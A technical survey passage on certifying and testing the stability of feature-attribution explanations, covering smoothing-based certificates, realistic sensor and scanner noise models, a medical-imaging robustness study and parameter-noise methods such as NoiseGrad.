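A model with one feature shows the problem. Suppose its prediction falls with slope −1 until the feature reaches 0, is flat between 0 and 1, and then rises with slope 1. With $r=1$, the smoothed saliency is −0.5 at 0 and +0.5 at 1. The prediction is the same at both points, but the cosine similarity between the two saliencies is −1, while the formula's lower bound is 0.447.

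The corrected bound is much less useful. Since $\lVert h\rVert$ can't exceed $M$, the bound guarantees something only if the two balls share more than half their volume. In high dimensions, this overlap shrinks quickly as the centers move apart. With $r=3.5$, the budget has to be below 0.17 on MNIST and below 0.012 on 224-pixel ImageNet images. At a budget of 0.5, the MNIST balls share only about 4.5% of their volume. Even the original formula can't give more than 0.46 in that case, so the reported values of 0.51 and 0.64 are inconsistent with that formula too.

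Wang and Kong attacked images 200,000 times for each setting and never found a similarity below their bound, but this doesn't prove that none exists. They also tried center smoothing, an earlier certificate for structured outputs, on smoothed saliency for MNIST. It guaranteed only that cosine similarity would be at least −0.21 at a budget of 0.1 and almost −1 at 0.5.

The smoothing itself may still help. When Integrated Gradients was attacked on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, smoothing with $r=0.5$ raised Kendall's correlation from 0.17 to 0.38. But for a network already trained to keep Integrated Gradients stable, smoothing lowered it from 0.51 to 0.45.

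### Certifying individual pixels

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) certify individual pixels in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, because a guarantee about a whole map doesn't tell a user which pixels to trust. They convert each attribution map to binary values, giving a pixel 1 if its score is in the top $K$% and 0 otherwise. They compute this binary map for many copies of the image with Gaussian noise added. If the probability of a pixel's majority value exceeds a threshold $\tau$, they certify that value within the radius $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$. Otherwise they abstain for that pixel.

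The experiments used $\sigma=0.15$, $\tau=0.75$ and 100 noisy copies, which gives a radius of 0.10 with 99.9% confidence. For a single pixel, at least 89 of the 100 copies must agree. A simple correction for testing all 50,176 pixels at once would raise that minimum to 96.

The experiments covered 12 explainers, five ImageNet networks and 100 images. When Anani and colleagues computed the scores for the input pixels, RISE had the highest share of certified pixels, followed by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, while Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients had almost none. RISE covers the image with random masks and averages them, weighted by the class score. All explainers did better when the scores were computed at the network's last spatial layer and then enlarged, which gives a coarser map.

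At the last layer of ResNet-18, saliency and Guided Backpropagation had very high certification rates because they produced nearly the same grid pattern regardless of the noise. Anani and colleagues also arranged four images in a grid and checked whether the certified top pixels fell inside the image of the target class. On this test, the two explainers did no better than chance.

The certificate applies to the majority vote, so the clean map can differ from that vote even when the input hasn't changed. It also doesn't cover the size of the scores, so a pixel whose score falls by 90% stays certified if it remains in the top $K$%.

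The radius is also small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of length 0.10 spread evenly over the image changes each value by 0.00026, or about a fifteenth of a brightness level on the 0–255 scale. Ghorbani and colleagues let their attacks change each value by up to 8 levels, which allows perturbations about 120 times as long.

### Adding features at random

Some guarantees use discrete noise, which hides or reveals whole features. In these guarantees, the explanation is a set of selected features, and the property tested is whether the prediction stays the same when the model also sees some of the others. This differs from stability of the attribution vector, because the attribution is not recomputed after the perturbation.

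Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, give a hard guarantee, meaning that no addition of up to $r$ features changes the prediction. They smooth the classifier by averaging its class probabilities over random masks that keep each feature with probability $\lambda$. Revealing one more feature matters only in the masks that keep it, so it changes any class probability by at most $\lambda$. In the worst case, each new feature lowers the top class by $\lambda$ and raises the runner-up by $\lambda$. The prediction is therefore safe as long as the number of added features is below

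$$\frac{p_1-p_2}{2\lambda},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two highest smoothed probabilities for the selected features.

Xue and colleagues multiply by the noise because adding it would give hidden features non-zero values and leak information about them to the model.

The gap between two probabilities is at most 1, so $\lambda=0.25$ can't certify more than two added features, and at that setting the classifier receives only a quarter of the features on average. A smaller $\lambda$ certifies more additions but makes the classifier less accurate.

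Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, replace the hard guarantee with soft stability, the share of all additions of up to $r$ features that leave the prediction unchanged. The tester draws $N$ additions at random and counts. By Hoeffding's inequality, the estimate is within $\epsilon$ of the true share with probability at least $1-\eta$ if

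$$N\ge\frac{\log(2/\eta)}{2\epsilon^2} .$$

With $\epsilon=\eta=0.1$, this is 150 draws for any classifier and any number of features. The method can certify the original classifier because it doesn't need a smoothed one.

Each photograph was divided into 196 patches, and the 49 with the highest scores were selected. LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than the gradient-based explainers, and all beat a random selection. The differences were less clear for RoBERTa, a language model. The hard certificates hardly distinguished the explainers.

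Soft stability can be high even when an explanation omits a decisive feature. Suppose that adding one of the 147 unselected patches always changes the prediction. The explanation then has no hard guarantee even for a single addition. But only 2% of the possible additions of up to three patches include that patch, so soft stability is 98%.

Jin and colleagues draw uniformly from all sets of up to $r$ patches, so the radius is only an upper limit on the number of patches added. At $r=3$, 98% of the sets contain exactly three patches, because there are far more sets of three than smaller sets. At $r=100$, a typical draw adds only about 74 patches, because most subsets of the 147 patches contain about half of them. Results at larger radii would therefore be almost identical to those at $r=100$.

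Jin and colleagues also propose a "hard" certificate based on sampling. If 22 sampled additions all preserve the prediction, the tester can be 90% confident that at most 10% of possible additions change it. Adding up to three patches gives 529,544 possible sets, so about 53,000 could still change the prediction. This is much weaker than the hard guarantee from multiplicative smoothing, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their certificates are statistical rather than adversarial.

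Mild smoothing, with $\lambda$ of at least 0.5, often made predictions more stable with little loss of accuracy. The proposed explanation is that masking shrinks an interaction between $k$ features by a factor of $\lambda^k$. However, the proof treats the distance to the decision boundary as fixed, and smoothing can shrink that distance too. If smoothing shrinks everything by the same factor, no prediction changes and stability doesn't improve.

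*EnsembleSHAP* (2026) uses random subsets to provide a different guarantee, that an explanation will include some of the words an attacker has changed. On text classification, it dropped 80% of the features in each of 10,000 samples. The certified detection rate rose when the explanation listed more words and fell when the attacker could change more words.

### Bounds for removal-based explainers

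Explainers such as SHAP and occlusion score features by comparing predictions with and without them. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) bounds how much these scores can change. The bounds do not require smoothing the model, but they assume that moving the input by a distance $\Delta$ changes the prediction by at most $L\Delta$, and that predictions stay between $-B$ and $B$.

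If the explainer replaces absent features with fixed values, or with values drawn from the data independently of the known features, each partial prediction also changes by at most $L\Delta$. A SHAP score is a weighted average of differences between two such predictions, so it changes by at most $2L\Delta$. The whole vector of $d$ scores therefore changes by at most

$$2\sqrt d\,L\,\Delta .$$

The bound is weaker when absent features are drawn from their conditional distribution given the known ones, because a change in a known feature then also changes the replacement values. If $C$ limits how fast the conditional distributions can change, $L$ becomes $L+2BC$. For two standardised Gaussian features, $C$ is 1.54 at a correlation of 0.9 and 4.99 at 0.99.

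These bounds can be very loose. For a linear model with 100 weights of 1, $L$ is 10 and the SHAP bound is $200\Delta$, but with fixed replacement values the scores change by exactly $\Delta$. A constant model has $L=0$ and its SHAP scores are always zero, but the conditional bound still allows a change of $8.7\Delta$ when $B=1$ and the correlation is 0.9.

The bounds hold for any noise distribution, whether Gaussian, skewed or heavy-tailed. If each of the $d$ features has independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the total variance of the SHAP scores with fixed replacement values is at most $4d^2L^2\sigma^2$. This total variance therefore falls to zero as $\sigma$ does, unlike the variance of saliency at a kink.

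Lin and colleagues also compare two models on the same input. If the models' predictions never differ by more than $\kappa$, their SHAP vectors differ by at most $2\sqrt d\,\kappa$. With conditional replacement, the predictions need to be close only on realistic inputs, but the other two methods can create unrealistic combinations of features, so they require the predictions to be close everywhere. A lender could exploit this by training a model that discriminates against real applicants but not against the artificial ones these methods create. Conditional replacement thus gives a stronger guarantee than the other two methods when the model changes, although its guarantee is weaker when the input changes.

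*Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) describes work by Wicker and colleagues that directly certifies that gradient-based explanations remain stable when the input or the model's parameters change. The paper's own method, ViTAX, explains a classification by finding pixels that can change by up to $\epsilon$ with a guarantee that the model will not, for example, reclassify a 7 as a 9. Sarpong and Commey still consider it an open problem to certify a limit on how much an attribution map can change.

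### Norm balls and sensor errors

A valid certificate may not cover the errors of a real sensor. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 has a typical length of 3.9 on a 224-pixel colour image. That is 39 times the radius that Anani and colleagues certified, so practically every noisy image would fall outside it. A single faulty pixel turning from mid-grey to white is also too large a change, with a length of 0.87. The certified ball also contains many finely tuned perturbations that no sensor would produce.

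If the error distribution is known, sampling from it gives a more relevant guarantee. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any noise distribution, including heavy-tailed ones, because the tester only counts successes. As with soft stability, 150 draws are enough to estimate how often the top feature stays the same. But showing with 95% confidence that it changes less than once in 1,000 cases takes about 3,000 draws with no change.

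## Errors modelled on real instruments and data

To sample from an instrument's errors, a tester needs a formula for them. Good formulas can be derived from physics for many sensors, but most models receive images that software has already processed, which can change the kind of noise.

### Photon noise, speckle and faulty pixels

Photons arrive independently, so their counts follow a Poisson distribution. At brightness $x$, photon noise has standard deviation $\sqrt{x/c}$, where $c$ is the average count of a white pixel. Brighter pixels therefore have more noise.

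In the raw sensor signal, Poisson noise has a standard deviation proportional to the square root of the brightness $x$. Before saving a photograph, a camera typically raises the brightness to a power of about 1/2.2, which multiplies small errors by the slope of that curve, $x^{-0.55}/2.2$. The standard deviation in the saved file is then proportional to $x^{-0.05}$, which is almost constant. A white pixel has only about a fifth less noise than one that received 1% as much light. YAMLE, a machine-learning library with an adapted copy of the corruptions in ImageNet-C (a standard benchmark of corrupted photographs), applies the Poisson formula to the saved values instead, which makes dark areas much less noisy than bright ones, unlike in a typical photograph.

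Speckle is an interference pattern in ultrasound and optical coherence tomography (OCT), which images the retina with light. Both methods add up waves reflected by many tiny structures with unrelated phases. By the central limit theorem, the sum has two independent, roughly Gaussian components. The intensity is the sum of their squares, which follows an exponential distribution with skewness 2 and kurtosis 9. Its standard deviation equals its mean, so the noise is multiplicative. Speckle grains usually cover several pixels, so errors in neighbouring pixels are correlated.

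The benchmark formula for speckle is $x+sx\varepsilon$, where $s$ is the strength and $\varepsilon$ is an independent standard Gaussian draw for each value. This noise is multiplicative, like real speckle, but lacks its skewness, heavy tail and correlation. Scanners also tend to display the logarithm of the intensity, which makes the speckle additive. The displayed speckle has the same variance in bright and dark tissue, a skewness of −1.14 and a kurtosis of 5.4. Applying the benchmark formula to such an image instead adds noise whose variance depends on pixel brightness, with a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 3 at each pixel.

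*ConwayNet* attributes impulse noise to dead pixels and bit errors. The usual simulation turns a share $\rho$ of pixels black or white, so half of the impulses on a black pixel change nothing and the rest turn it white. At $\rho=0.03$, this gives a skewness of 8 and a kurtosis of about 65, compared with 0 and 33 for a mid-grey pixel. Real bit errors have heavier tails than this simulation. Flipping a random bit of an 8-bit value changes it by between 1 and 128 levels. If this happens to 1% of pixels, the kurtosis is about 480, compared with 100 for black-or-white impulses on mid-grey pixels at the same rate.

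### Magnetic resonance, compression and missing entries

A magnetic resonance scanner measures a signal with two components, and the image shows its magnitude. MONAI, a library for medical imaging, describes the resulting Rician noise as the effect of taking this magnitude when both components have Gaussian noise of equal variance. TorchIO's *Noise*, part of the documentation of a similar library, gives the formula

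$$I_{\text{noisy}}=\sqrt{(I+n_1)^2+n_2^2},$$

where $I$ is the true intensity and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the two errors. Suppose that both have mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. Where the true signal is zero, the noisy one averages $1.25\sigma$, with variance $0.43\sigma^2$ and skewness 0.63. At $I=3\sigma$, the bias is down to $0.17\sigma$ and the variance is $0.93\sigma^2$, so the noise is already close to Gaussian.

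Using Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ everywhere therefore gives the dark background more than twice its true noise variance and omits the bias. In a linear model, this bias shifts a background pixel's average gradient-times-input attribution from zero to $1.25\sigma$ times the pixel's coefficient.

JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, writes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, and rounds the coefficients. A rounding error in one coefficient changes the whole block, so pixel errors within a block are correlated. At quality 25, the mildest setting in YAMLE for images larger than 64 pixels, the average brightness of a block can change only in steps of four levels. Compressing the same image twice at the same setting gives the same error, so repeated runs show no attribution variance. To get variation, the tester could shift the image by a few pixels before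 compressing it, which moves the block boundaries.

Tabular data may have missing values, for example because a patient skipped a test. Suppose a value $x$ is missing with probability $\rho$ and software replaces it with the median $m$, as in the experiment in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. The error is then $m-x$ with probability $\rho$ and zero otherwise. Its variance, $\rho(1-\rho)(x-m)^2$, is largest for patients whose values are far from the median. If a laboratory loses a whole blood sample, several entries go missing together, so their errors are correlated.

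| Error | Skewed | Heavy-tailed | Heteroscedastic | Structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photon noise, raw signal | in dim areas | slightly, in dim areas | yes | no |
| Speckle, raw intensity | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Speckle, benchmark formula | no | no | yes | no |
| Impulse noise | except on mid-grey | if rare | yes | no |
| Rician noise | in dark areas | barely | yes | no |
| JPEG compression | depends on image | depends on image | yes | yes |
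| Missing entries | unless half are missing | if rare | yes | if lost together |

A library function's name may not match the noise it produces. YAMLE's "additive Gaussian noise" for tabular data is documented as scaling with the feature's range, but the code multiplies the noise by the feature's own value. This is the benchmark formula for speckle. If the features have been standardised, an average value is zero, so a patient with that value gets no noise on that feature.

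### Medical images under corruption and attack

For their benchmark *MedMNIST-C*, Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2024) chose corruptions for 12 medical image datasets by reviewing the literature on each imaging technique. Each corruption has five levels of severity. Speckle is the only random noise applied to OCT and breast ultrasound images, while chest X-rays and skin photographs also get Gaussian, impulse and photon noise. None of the datasets contains magnetic resonance images.

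Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, used three of these corruptions to test explanations. The study, which appeared in the journal *Machine Learning*, covers three datasets:

| Dataset | Images | Classes | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DermaMNIST | skin lesions | 7 | 2,005 |
| OCTMNIST | retinal scans | 4 | 1,000 |
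| PneumoniaMNIST | chest X-rays of children | 2 | 624 |

Repetto and colleagues trained four convolutional networks (ResNet50, DenseNet121, VGG16 and ConvNeXt) and four vision transformers (MedViT, ViT, DeiT and PiT). For the convolutional networks, they tested saliency, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and its variants Grad-CAM++ and FinerCAM. For the transformers, they tested AttnLRP, which extends Layer-wise Relevance Propagation to attention layers, and LibraGrad, which changes how gradients pass back through a transformer. They combined LibraGrad with Grad-CAM++.

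The corruptions were speckle, JPEG compression and reduced contrast, which moves every pixel towards the image's average. The tests also included an attribution attack that lowered the scores of the highest-ranking pixels while keeping the predicted class. The attack could change each pixel value by at most 2/255, took up to 100 steps and used 100 random images per explainer.

Their measures were SSIM, Euclidean distance and a new one called convolution density agreement. To calculate it, they average each map over 3-by-3 neighbourhoods, scale it to sum to 1, and subtract the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two maps from 1. Identical maps score 1, and maps with no overlap score 0. A single highlighted pixel that moves by one place still scores 0.67, but because the neighbourhoods are small, one that moves by three places scores 0.

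On DermaMNIST, the order of the two transformer explainers depended on the perturbation. These are the average scores for MedViT, which classified 93% of the clean test images correctly:

| Perturbation | AttnLRP, agreement | LibraGrad, agreement | AttnLRP, SSIM | LibraGrad, SSIM | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 96% |
| Reduced contrast | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 92% |
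| JPEG | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 72% |
| Speckle | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 72% |

Accuracy under attack was measured on only the 100 attacked images. AttnLRP was far more stable under attack, but LibraGrad had higher agreement under all three corruptions. The same reversal between attack and speckle occurred in 10 of the 12 combinations of transformer and dataset. (For PiT on DermaMNIST under attack, one table in the paper gives LibraGrad's agreement as 0.75 and another gives 0.50, but AttnLRP's 0.85 is higher than both.) The reversal was less common when measured by SSIM. On DermaMNIST, it then occurred for MedViT and PiT but not the other two transformers.

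Grad-CAM++ also had much higher agreement under natural corruption than under attack. On DermaMNIST with ResNet50, its agreement was 0.94 under reduced contrast and 0.83 under both JPEG and speckle, but 0.62 under attack. Its agreement was higher under speckle than under attack in 10 of the 12 combinations of convolutional network and dataset, and both exceptions involved ConvNeXt.

A plausible reason is that Grad-CAM++ produces a coarse map from a late layer, where many small pixel errors can average out. An attacker instead chooses errors that add up. The ratio of worst-case to random change would therefore be large for Grad-CAM++, although Repetto and colleagues didn't measure it.

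### What could explain the reversals?

The attack and the corruptions differ in size as well as kind. The attack's limit of 2/255 is 0.0078 on a scale from 0 to 1. The mildest speckle in YAMLE for images of this size has $s=0.15$, so the noise on a mid-grey pixel has a standard deviation of 0.075, nearly ten times that limit. Di Salvo and colleagues set their own strengths for each dataset, so the actual ratio may differ, but their design does not make the sizes equal. One explainer might be more stable under small perturbations and another under large ones, whether or not an adversary chose them.

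Random signs with the same budget of 2/255 would distinguish between the two explanations for the reversal. If LibraGrad is more stable than AttnLRP under random signs, the attack's choice of direction caused the reversal. If AttnLRP is still more stable, the size or structure of the corruption must matter.

A second difference is that speckle changed some predictions, whereas the attack left every prediction unchanged. MedViT's accuracy fell by 21 percentage points under speckle, so at least 21% of its predictions changed, and ResNet50's accuracy on PneumoniaMNIST fell from 94% to 64%. Repetto and colleagues included the images whose predictions changed, so part of the change in the attributions may be legitimate. But reducing contrast lowered MedViT's accuracy by only one percentage point, and LibraGrad still had the higher agreement, so changed predictions are unlikely to explain the whole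 reversal.

The kind of noise matters for predictions too. In *HOLE*, a vision transformer's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 96.0% to 91.5% under Gaussian noise and to 62.0% under salt-and-pepper noise, although the salt-and-pepper noise was probably also larger. Di Salvo and colleagues found that training a network on corrupted images raised its average score on the corrupted test sets by 9.2 points on a 100-point scale. The gain was only 4.0 points when they left the tested category of corruption out of the training, so robustness to one kind of noise transferred only partly to others.

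The attack may also have been weaker for some explainers than for others. On DermaMNIST, saliency had these agreement scores:

| Network | Attack | Speckle |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| VGG16 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.49 | 0.64 |

The first three networks use ReLUs, and the published algorithm doesn't swap them for a smooth function, as is usual, so the gradient the attacker needs is zero between kinks. ConvNeXt has a smooth activation function, and it is the only one of the four on which the attack did more damage than speckle. The attack on Grad-CAM++ avoids the zero gradient because the activations in its map change with the input even between kinks. Grad-CAM++ may therefore look weaker partly because the search against it is more effective.

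Other details limit what the comparison of explainers shows. DeepLIFT and gradient times input have identical results on ConvNeXt for every corruption and dataset, even in the standard deviations. The software probably had no DeepLIFT rule for ConvNeXt's activation function and used the ordinary gradient instead. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (Kowsar, 2026) excluded PneumoniaMNIST because the measures varied too much on it, which is a reason to give the results on that dataset less weight.

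The measures can favour certain explainers. Agreement favours broad maps. If two unrelated maps each spread their scores evenly over a random 60% of the image after smoothing, their agreement is 0.60 by chance, compared with 0.10 for maps that cover 10%. Euclidean distance favours narrow maps. With scores of 0 or 1 on a 224-by-224 image, two unrelated maps are 158 apart if each highlights half the pixels, but only 32 apart if each highlights 1%. This may be why SmoothGrad had a better (lower) distance than Grad-CAM++ under speckle (9.6 against 25.3 for ResNet50 on DermaMNIST), while Grad-CAM++ had better agreement and SSIM. Dividing the distance by the length of the clean map, as the MUE does with variance, would make the comparison fairer.

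### SmoothGrad's constant score

Repetto and colleagues conclude that SmoothGrad is the most robust explainer overall for convolutional networks. Its results for ResNet50 on DermaMNIST are suspiciously constant:

| Perturbation | Agreement | SSIM | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0.78 | 0.62 | 9.49 |
| Reduced contrast | 0.77 | 0.62 | 9.54 |
| JPEG | 0.77 | 0.61 | 9.59 |
| Speckle | 0.75 | 0.61 | 9.60 |

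These perturbations differ greatly in size and structure, and two of them cut the network's accuracy by at least 14 percentage points, so a real response to them would probably vary more. On PneumoniaMNIST, the SSIM also varied little, from 0.61 to 0.64.

SmoothGrad's own sampling error could produce this pattern. If two runs on the same clean image give very different maps, that difference can hide the effect of the perturbation.

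As a control, the tester should run SmoothGrad twice on each clean image with different random seeds. If the SSIM between the two maps is also about 0.62, the perturbations have no detectable effect beyond sampling error. If it is close to 1, the perturbations do change the maps. The tester should also compare maps of different images, since unrelated maps might have an SSIM of 0.62 just because they share a dark background. In that case, the perturbations could have destroyed the explanation.

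Increasing the number of noisy copies is another check. If SSIM behaves like a correlation and only sampling error keeps it below 1, the sampling variance is 0.61 times the variance of the underlying map. Four times as many copies would cut that ratio to 0.15 and raise the SSIM from 0.62 to about 0.87. If the perturbations are responsible for the low SSIM, extra copies would raise it much less.

Sampling error also interferes with the attack. At each step, the algorithm recomputes the explanation and keeps the image with the lowest score for the original top pixels. If the explainer is random, the best image from 100 steps may have scored low by chance, and the damage would partly disappear when the tester recomputes the map. Using the same noise draws at every step would prevent this, but the tester should then evaluate the final image with fresh draws.

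### Perturbations that stay near the data

Real data usually occupy a small part of the space of possible inputs. In freight records, for instance, heavy shipments tend to be bulky. Adding independent noise to weight and volume can produce a ten-tonne shipment with the volume of a shoebox, and the model's behaviour on such an input may be a poor guide to its behaviour on real shipments.

Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues generate perturbed inputs that resemble the observed data. Their chapter in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Guidotti, Schmid and Longo, 2025) relies on the manifold hypothesis, the assumption that data lie near a surface with fewer dimensions than there are features. They use a robustness score between 0 and 1 to compare explanations before and after perturbation, and it can be computed without knowing the true attribution or retraining the model. They test the method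 on eight tabular datasets with three explainers designed for neural networks, including DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, and also combine the explainers' feature rankings into one.

Noise that keeps perturbed inputs near the data can give very different results from independent noise. If standardised weight and volume have a correlation of 0.95 and the noise has the same correlation, the variance of a score proportional to weight minus volume is a twentieth of what it would be under independent noise of the same size. For a score proportional to weight plus volume, the variance nearly doubles.

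Vascotto and colleagues left out LIME, SHAP, saliency and gradient times input because earlier work had found them unstable. This makes sense for choosing a reliable explainer, but leaves open whether these four would look more stable under realistic perturbations. Unrealistic test inputs could explain some of their known instability, but not LIME's variation between runs on the same input.

A perturbation near the data may not be a realistic measurement error. A faulty scale changes the recorded weight but not the volume, so real errors can produce combinations of weight and volume that this method avoids. Perturbations near the data show whether similar shipments get similar explanations. Testing whether one shipment's explanation stays stable under a weighing error requires noise modelled on the scale's errors.

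### Fitting the noise to repeated measurements

The surest way to find an instrument's errors is to measure the same thing several times. A tester can photograph a motionless scene repeatedly, calculate each pixel's mean and variance, and plot the variance against the mean. If the errors are photon noise plus constant electronic noise, the points fall on a straight line, $\alpha x+\beta$, where $x$ is the mean brightness. If the variance is 0.0021 at brightness 0.2 and 0.0081 at brightness 0.8, then $\alpha=0.01$ and $\beta=0.0001$. For multiplicative noise, the variance grows with the square of the mean.

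Two exposures are enough to fit the line if there are many pixels. The variance estimate for a single pixel has a relative error of 141% under Gaussian noise, but averaging over 10,000 independent pixels of similar brightness reduces this to 1.4%. The tester needs at least three exposures to estimate skewness, because the difference between two independent draws from the same distribution is always symmetric. If the errors are exponential, for example, the difference follows a Laplace distribution.

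Pooling errors from pixels of different brightness can make heteroscedastic noise look heavy-tailed. The benchmark formula for speckle adds Gaussian noise at every pixel, but if brightness is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the pooled errors have a kurtosis of 5.4, close to the 6 of a Laplace distribution. A tester who fits Laplace noise to the pooled errors would add far too much noise to dark pixels.

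With enough repeated exposures, the tester can skip the noise model and run the explainer on each one. The spread of the attributions then reflects any skewness, heavy tails and correlations in the noise, without the tester having to make assumptions about them. A fitted model is still useful when repeated measurements are expensive or harmful, as with X-rays, and for estimating rare events that a few exposures would miss.

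Repeated measurements don't reveal errors that are the same every time. A dead pixel is black in every exposure and so has no variance, and a scale that always reads 0.3 tonnes too high gives consistent weights. That scale would always move a 9.8-tonne shipment past the kink at 10 tonnes in the carrier's tariff, and the saliency of weight would be 5 instead of 2, with no spread. Only a comparison with a known weight or a second instrument would expose the error.

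## Uncertainty in the model's parameters

Retraining a network on the same data from a different random start produces different weights and often different attributions, even for a perfectly measured input. Parameter noise represents this variation among the models that the same data and training procedure could have produced.

Whether the variation matters depends on the purpose of the explanation. *But Are You Sure?* (Marx, Park and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between auditing a model and learning about the world. An auditor of a lender's model has the exact weights that decide each application, so other possible weights are irrelevant. A scientist using attributions to learn which atmospheric conditions bring rain needs to know whether an equally good model would lead to the same answer.

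### Independent noise and the posterior

The simplest parameter noise adds an independent Gaussian draw of the same size to every weight. Bayesian statistics derives the distribution from the data instead. It starts with a prior $p(\theta)$, which describes the parameters before training, and multiplies it by the probability of the training data $D$ under each setting of the parameters:

$$p(\theta\mid D)\propto p(D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta).$$

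The result is the posterior, which gives more probability to parameters that fit the data well.

Suppose a linear model predicts the price of a trip from its distance and driving time, both standardised, with a correlation of 0.95 between them. Long trips nearly always take a long time, so the data determine the sum of the two coefficients well but their difference poorly. The difference decides which feature has the higher saliency. With a flat prior and Gaussian errors in the prices, the coefficients have a posterior correlation of −0.95. Adding independent noise with the same two variances to the coefficients instead makes the variance of the sum 20 times too large and the variance of the difference about half its correct value.

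Posteriors can also be heavy-tailed. *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (Fortuin, Ober and colleagues, 2021) examined the weights of trained image networks. In a fully connected network for MNIST, the weights had heavier tails than a Gaussian and roughly followed a Laplace distribution. In a ResNet for CIFAR-10, the tails were heavy in early layers and close to Gaussian in later ones, and neighbouring weights in the same convolutional filter were correlated. According to *Posterior and variational inference for deep neural networks with heavy-tailed weights* (2024), weights that start Gaussian tend to become heavier-tailed during training.

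These results describe how weights vary across a trained layer, not how uncertain any one weight is. A layer's weights could follow a Laplace distribution even if each weight's posterior were a narrow Gaussian. The evidence is more relevant to weights that the data hardly constrain, because their posterior stays close to the prior. Fortuin and colleagues found that heavy-tailed priors improved the accuracy of fully connected Bayesian networks.

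A posterior can have several modes, which are separate regions of high probability. Many are equivalent, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but not the function. A layer of 100 units has about $10^{158}$ such arrangements, and saliency or SHAP gives the same attribution for all of them. In *Split personalities in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Yallup, Handley and colleagues (2022) found that most modes are equivalent in this sense, but that even very simple networks have some that aren't. *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* (2025) shows that different modes can lead to separate clusters of predictions, although sometimes only one mode has appreciable posterior probability.

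For larger networks, the best evidence comes from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a simulation that moves through the space of weights and, if run long enough, visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) reports that samples from a single run appeared to fall into three separate modes in a two-dimensional cross-section, but a cross-section can make a connected region look divided. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) also cautions that such simulations can take very long to move between modes, so their samples may not represent the true posterior.

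### NoiseGrad

Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021), in *NoiseGrad*, multiply each weight by its own Gaussian draw with mean 1 and standard deviation $\sigma$. They explain several of these perturbed networks and average the attributions. With $\varepsilon$ for a standard Gaussian draw, a weight $w$ becomes

$$w(1+\sigma\varepsilon)=w+\sigma w\,\varepsilon .$$

The noise therefore has standard deviation $\sigma|w|$, which makes it heteroscedastic. With $\sigma=0.1$, the standard deviation is 0.2 for a weight of 2 and 0.002 for a weight of 0.02, and a weight of zero never changes. If a layer's weights follow a Laplace distribution, the tenth that are largest in magnitude receive 60% of the total noise variance.

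Scaling the noise to each weight's size suits ReLU networks. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged, and NoiseGrad treats the two versions identically, while additive noise of constant size does not. However, a weight's posterior uncertainty depends on how closely the data determine the weight, not on the weight's size.

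Bykov and colleagues describe their noise as a crude approximation to a tempered posterior, a posterior made deliberately wider. They recommend the $\sigma$ that reduces the network's advantage over guessing by about 5%. With ten equally common classes, a network's accuracy would fall from 90% to 86%. They want to include models whose decision boundaries pass close to the input, so the spread of the resulting attributions doesn't estimate how uncertain the explanation is.

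Unlike noise in the final layer alone, which Chiaburu and colleagues used in their experiment, NoiseGrad also moves kinks. Suppose a network computes the carrier's surcharge as $3\max(0,wx-b)$, where $x$ is the shipment in tonnes, $w=1$ and $b=10$. If NoiseGrad perturbs both $w$ and $b$ with $\sigma=0.01$, the kink moves by about 0.14 tonnes and falls below the 9.7-tonne shipment in 1.6% of draws. Averaging over the draws makes saliency change gradually instead of jumping at the kink. That may be why NoiseGrad made saliency more stable when Bykov and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits with photographic backgrounds. Max-sensitivity fell from 0.076 to 0.022 with NoiseGrad and to 0.059 with SmoothGrad.

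### The explanation distribution

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, define the explanation distribution as the distribution of attributions for one input when the model is a random draw from the plausible ones. If $q$ is the distribution of the parameters and $e_\theta(x)$ the attribution under parameters $\theta$, the probability that the attribution falls in a set $A$ is

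$$Q_x(A)=q\big(\{\theta: e_\theta(x)\in A\}\big).$$

The definition works for any $q$, including a posterior or the set of networks trained with different random seeds. For a random explainer such as LIME, the total variance is the variance between models plus the average variance between runs on the same model. Separating the two requires several runs per model.

A mean and variance can describe this distribution very badly. Suppose standardised distance $d$ and driving time $t$ are equal for every trip in the training data. One model predicts $d$ and another predicts $2t-d$, so their predictions agree on all of these trips. For a trip with $d=t=1$, gradient times input gives distance a score of +1 in the first model and −1 in the second. If half of all training runs end in each model, the score has mean 0 and variance 1. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance would put 38% of the scores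 between −0.5 and 0.5, but neither model's score is in that range.

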